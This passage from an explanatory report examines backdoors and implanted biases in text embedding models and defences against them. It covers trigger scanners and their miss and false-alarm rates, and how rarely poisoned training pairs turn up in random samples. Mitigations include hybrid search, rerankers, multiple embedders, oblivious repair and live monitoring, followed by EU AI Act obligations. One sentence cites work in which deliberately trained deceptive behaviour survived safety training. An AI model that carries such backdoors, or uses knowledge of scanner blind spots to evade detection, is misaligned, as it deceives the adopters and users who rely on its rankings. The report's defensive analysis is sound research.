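Text is harder to search because a scanner can't gradually turn one word into another. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner of the same name that uses the model's weights to estimate which replacement word would bring unrelated texts closer together, then repeats the process with the new word. It identifies a word as a trigger if texts containing the word have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one another but below 0.4 with the same texts when the word is removed.

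The Patronus scanner flagged between 98.3% and 100% of backdoored language models, depending on the type of model, and none of 15 clean ones. Fifteen is too few to rule out frequent false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flags 18% of clean models would still pass all 15 about one time in twenty.

Finding every trigger in a model was harder. With its most thorough settings, Patronus found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers and 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers. The researchers had implanted only about half of the triggers it reported. The others seemed to be side effects of implanting several triggers at once. Searching 30 models took up to 32 hours on powerful hardware, or about an hour per model.

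These tests covered BERT and similar language models, not dense retrievers, and the triggers were fixed words or tokens. Zhao and colleagues argue that simpler checks on the input would catch triggers based on writing style, but they do not show that Patronus itself can find them. Patronus might miss the grammatical mistakes used as a trigger in one experiment on retrievers, because no single word was the trigger.

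The closest thing to a test for text embedders is AMDET, a scanner described in *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It examines the text encoders of CLIP and similar models, which people use to search for images. To detect a backdoor, it searches for an artificial token vector that makes the encoder represent all the other tokens in a text alike. On 3,600 models, half of them backdoored, it found 89% of the backdoors, and each scan took about five and a half minutes.

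Wang and colleagues found backdoor-like features in OpenAI's own CLIP, although nobody had put them there on purpose. AMDET has a step to filter out such features, but in one test on CLIP it still flagged about 40 of 300 clean models, or 13%. If one shared model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner with that error rate would raise about 133 false alarms for every real backdoor. A developer who gets an alarm would therefore need to run other tests before rejecting the model.

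A detector can also fail on a kind of backdoor it was not designed for. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models (2026)* tested a detector called BEAT on language-model classifiers with backdoors in the layer that looks up each token's vector. BEAT caught between 0% and 2% of inputs that contained a trigger, with false alarms limited to 5%.

No published scanner appears to have been tested on a text embedder with a value-laden distortion. The triggers in the CLIP experiments forced every text towards one fixed target, such as a picture of a cat. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation (2025)* tested existing defences on backdoored retrievers, but those retrievers searched for computer code.

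These scanners are also likely to miss such a distortion. If an embedder ranks hostile articles first whenever someone asks about a certain company, questions about the company's profits and its products can still have quite different vectors, so the company's name doesn't overwhelm the rest of the text. A constant political lean has no trigger to recover. For both distortions, a paired test on the right subject is more promising than a scan of the weights.

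### What the training data can add

A developer who has the training data can investigate where a bias came from. The purchasing company could count how often the training pairs match "reliable supplier" with firms from each region. If northern firms appear far more often, the model probably picked up its bias from the data. If the counts are balanced but the model still favours northern firms, the company has a reason to question the maker. The comparison would be rough, because no precise formula links a sentence embedder's training pairs to its associations.

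A developer can easily find planted training pairs by searching for them if they know what to search for, but is unlikely to find them by random sampling. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that put a backdoor in a model of images and text by altering less than 0.0001% of its training data. In a training set the size of OpenEmbed's, which has 51 million pairs, 0.0001% would be about 51 pairs. A random sample of 10,000 pairs would have only a 1% chance of including any of them. If the planted pairs mention the target company, a search for its name could find them immediately.

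A developer also has to trust that the maker published all the training pairs and did not alter the weights after training. Retraining the model on the published data and comparing the results could reveal a large discrepancy, but few adopters could afford it. A small discrepancy could be normal variation, since even two training runs on the same data differ slightly.

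## Protection when no test has found anything

Adopters can run every test they can afford and still not know whether a model contains a distortion. Several design choices limit the damage from an undetected distortion, mostly by reducing how much any single embedder affects what users see.

### Adding keyword search

Hybrid search runs a keyword search and a vector search for the same query and merges the two rankings. A common formula for merging them is

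score = 1/(60 + rank in vector search) + 1/(60 + rank in keyword search)

Suppose an altered embedder ranks an irrelevant advert first, but keyword search ranks it 200th. The advert scores 1/61 + 1/260, or about 0.0202. Any document in the top 38 of both searches scores higher, so few users will see the advert.

Hybrid search protects less well against a promoted document that is relevant. A hostile article about a supplier contains the supplier's name, so keyword search might rank it 14th when a buyer searches for that supplier. The article would then score about 0.0299, slightly more than a document ranked seventh in both searches. Keyword search also has a political lean, so adding it may not make political results more balanced.

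### Adding a reranker

The best evidence that a later stage can correct an embedder's bias concerns a bias unrelated to values. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tested whether retrievers overlook answers that appear late in a document. One test grouped 92,749 questions by where the answer began in a short passage. Another used questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote about the beginning, middle or end of 13,902 longer web texts. The table gives nDCG@10 for some of the models.

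| Model | Type | Short passages: answer in first 100 characters | Short passages: answer after 500 characters | Long texts: beginning | Long texts: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keyword search | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Embedder | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| bge-m3-dense | Embedder | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| NV-embed-v2 | Embedder | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
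| ColBERTv2 | One vector per token | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Reranker | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Most embedders did worse when the answer came late in the text, while the scores of all three rerankers varied by less than 0.02 with the answer's position. To save computation, the researchers tested the rerankers and the ColBERT-style models on smaller samples of the questions, so comparing one model's scores across positions is safer than comparing different models.

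An embedder has to compress a document into one vector before any query arrives, and details near the end tend to get lost. A reranker processes the query and the document together, so it can find the answer anywhere in the document.

A reranker may not correct an embedder's political or social lean. It can read a left-wing and a right-wing article in full and still prefer the same side as the embedder, especially if both models learned from similar data. Training on relevance labels may not remove this preference. It penalises a reranker for missing a passage with the answer at the end, because that passage is the correct result. But when two articles are equally relevant, it doesn't penalise the reranker for repeatedly putting the same side first.

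A reranker also can't restore a document that the embedder left off the shortlist. If the shortlist has 100 documents and the application shows ten, a lean that moves documents by five places will rarely push one that belonged in the top ten off the shortlist, but a distortion that moves a supplier's documents below 100th place will remove them. A longer shortlist reduces the embedder's influence but increases the reranker's, so the adopter should choose a reranker from a different maker and run paired tests on it too.

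### Using several embedders

An adopter can also search with three embedders from unrelated makers and rank each document by the median of its three positions. If an altered embedder ranks a hostile article first and the other two rank it 14th and 17th, the median is 14. Wherever the altered embedder ranks the article, the median stays between 14 and 17. This works even against a secret trigger that the adopter doesn't know exists.

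The median does not protect against a bias that all three models share, such as the shift towards the asker's side that all five dense retrievers showed on political questions. Biases that differ between makers, like those of Mistral's and Cohere's embedders in the CV tests, could partly cancel out. The adopter also has to maintain three indexes and encode every query three times. No published study appears to have measured how well this arrangement limits an implanted distortion.

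### Mixing viewpoints on purpose

A search engine can deliberately select results from different sides instead of trying to make its embedder neutral. This is difficult with ordinary vectors, which place articles on the same event close together even if their positions on it differ. In *PRISM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore built a second set of vectors that represents only political positions.

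They started with news articles labelled by the political rating of their outlet, and grouped them by subject. Groups with widely varying ratings counted as controversial topics. For each topic, a language model described the typical left-wing and right-wing positions. Another model then scored how well an article matched each description, and the article's entry for that topic was

right-wing score − left-wing score

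If an article on healthcare funding scores 0.9 for the left-wing position and 0.2 for the right-wing one, its value for that topic is −0.7. Topics that matter little to the article get zero, so a person can read the vector directly.

A simple classifier using these vectors identified the political label of 86.1% of articles in one collection, compared with 45% to 51% for five other models. In a second collection, it identified 73.5%. A specialised political model scored 85.7% there, but it had trained on the test articles.

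For retrieval, the researchers used an ordinary embedder to measure relevance and the political vectors to measure how much the selected articles differed from one another. At the same level of relevance, PRISM's results were more politically diverse than those of the other models.

Diversity here means the average difference in rating between pairs of articles, so an even split between the far left and the far right gets the highest score, and ten centrist articles get zero. Each article's rating is its outlet's, so the result is stronger evidence that PRISM mixes outlets than that it mixes arguments. Sun and colleagues tested only English-language US news, and their method needs more computation than an ordinary embedder.

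PRISM protects only against bias in the attribute it was built for. The ordinary embedder still measures relevance, so mixing left-wing and right-wing articles won't correct any bias it has towards one supplier or region.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Two of these researchers had also helped prove in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable.

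Their introductory example is a program that does arithmetic but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, such as 20. The program computes 37 + 20 = 57 and 45 − 20 = 25, then adds the results to get 82. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the calculation with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is very likely to be right even if the user doesn't know which inputs cause errors.

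For a machine-learning model, the guarantee is that the repaired model behaves almost exactly like one from a clean source, regardless of what the attacker did. It rests on two conditions. The original model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with random samples. The correct answers must also follow a simple pattern of a known type, which the user generally has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues cover these types:

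- **Fourier-heavy functions**, which include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few yes-or-no inputs. The method produces a complete clean model.
- **Linear and polynomial functions**, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs or of their products and powers. The method produces a clean answer for one input at a time.

For a linear function, the method picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input of interest and gets the model's answers for both. If the answers are 9 at a distance of 4 and 13 at a distance of 6, the answer rises by 2 per unit of distance, which gives an estimate of 1 for the input of interest. The method repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates.

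The basic version magnifies errors, so guaranteeing an answer within 0.01 for inputs of 1,000 numbers requires a model that is accurate to within 0.0000005 on most inputs. An attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the 0.01 margin, which would be a serious weakness in search, where a difference of 0.001 can decide which document makes the top ten. A second version prevents the attacker from pushing answers systematically in one direction, but it assumes that any errors in the correct answers are harmless noise.

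These results are still far from applying to embedders. Nobody can add a random text to a query and subtract its effect afterwards, as the user did with the number 20. There is also no reason to think relevance is a linear or polynomial function of a text's words. And if the "correct" answers contain an association, as they would if they came from past clicks that favoured men, the repaired model will reproduce it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually protect real-world models.

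An adopter could try something similar by rephrasing each query in several ways and merging the results. This might defeat a trigger that depends on an exact phrase or a grammatical mistake, but not a preference tied to a company, because every version of the query would still name the company. Goldwasser and colleagues make the related point that averaging a model's answers over similar inputs can fail as a defence, because an attacker can corrupt all the similar inputs too.

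### Whether fine-tuning removes a distortion

Adopters who fine-tune an embedding model may not erase what its maker implanted. Kaneko cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found that deceptive behaviour deliberately trained into text-generating language models persisted through safety training. There appears to be no equivalent study of value-laden distortions in embedding models.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the new training pairs. If a trigger never appears in those pairs, the training does not directly correct the model's response to it, although changes to shared weights may weaken that response by accident. A bias that affects ordinary queries is more likely to change, but it could grow or shrink. The adopter should therefore repeat any paired tests after fine-tuning.

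### Monitoring live results

An adopter can keep measuring results after launch. Suppose a purchasing tool handles 2,000 searches a week, and a northern supplier usually comes first in half of them. The standard error of the weekly share is about 1.1 percentage points. An alarm set for shifts of three times that, about 3.4 points, would go off by chance roughly once in 370 weeks. If the adopter monitors 50 attributes, it can expect a false alarm about every seven weeks.

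This detects changes, so it misses a bias that was there from the start. To look for one, the company needs an outside comparison, such as other embedding models' results on a sample of the same queries. It should also record the documents ranked 11th to 50th, which users never see.

Two other checks take little effort. Counting how many unrelated queries return each document can expose a planted one, like the skirt advert that appeared for a question about an actor. An adopter who uses a paid interface can also send the same 1,000 texts every month and compare the new vectors with the old ones to see whether the maker has changed the model.

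Monitoring may require sensitive information, such as people's ethnic origin or political opinions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets developers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct certain serious biases. They may do so only exceptionally, when other data would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards. This provision does not require them to look for bias.

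Providers of high-risk systems must still have a monitoring system and a plan, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

### What makers disclose

Model cards rarely give adopters much useful information. The warning about bias in EmbeddingGemma's card, for example, is only general. Unlike the makers of OpenEmbed, most makers of leading multimodal embedders also do not release all their training data.

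A more useful model card would report the results of paired tests and the queries used. EU law does not require this of open-source developers of ordinary AI components. Recital 89 of the AI Act says only that these developers should be encouraged to publish model cards and data sheets.

### Whether EU duties for general-purpose models reach embedders

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, to document them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

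An embedder produces vectors, so it normally fails this test no matter how much computing its training took. But the guidelines allow exceptions for models that fail the test and still show significant generality. Someone could argue that a large embedder is general because it supports search, classification and clustering in many products. The Act's recital 98 strengthens that argument, because it treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained by self-supervision on large amounts of data. The maker could reply that all these uses rely on one narrow ability, comparing inputs. The guidelines exclude a speech transcription model as too narrow, even though it generates text and passes the computing threshold.

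Many embedders are built from general-purpose language models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Turning a language model into an embedder would usually take far less. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

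If an embedding model did qualify, its maker would have to tell adopters what type of data it was trained on, where the data came from and how it was selected. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from this, but they still have to publish a summary of the training content.

### What suppliers owe makers of high-risk systems

A separate duty applies to components of high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses the Act treats as high-risk. A tool that ranks CVs could therefore be covered, but an ordinary news search engine falls under none of them.

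Article 25 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model used in it to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment added the words "AI model". A month earlier, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, had interpreted "components" as including models.

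The duty does not apply to suppliers who make "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models" public under a free and open-source licence. The more natural reading is that open-source embedders are still exempt, because the list would not need to exclude general-purpose models if models could never be components. Someone could argue that they are no longer exempt, because the amendment did not add "AI model" to the list.

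On that reading, a recruitment company that downloads an open-source embedder can examine the weights but has no right to help from the maker. A company that pays for access to an embedder is entitled to an agreement with the maker, but may see only vectors unless it negotiates for more. It could ask for training data records, advance notice of changes and the results of any bias tests, though the maker may not have run any.

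The European Union has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. If a type of system is already on the market by then, it can stay on sale without new obligations until its design changes significantly. If replacing the embedder counts as a significant change, companies will have another reason to keep their current one.
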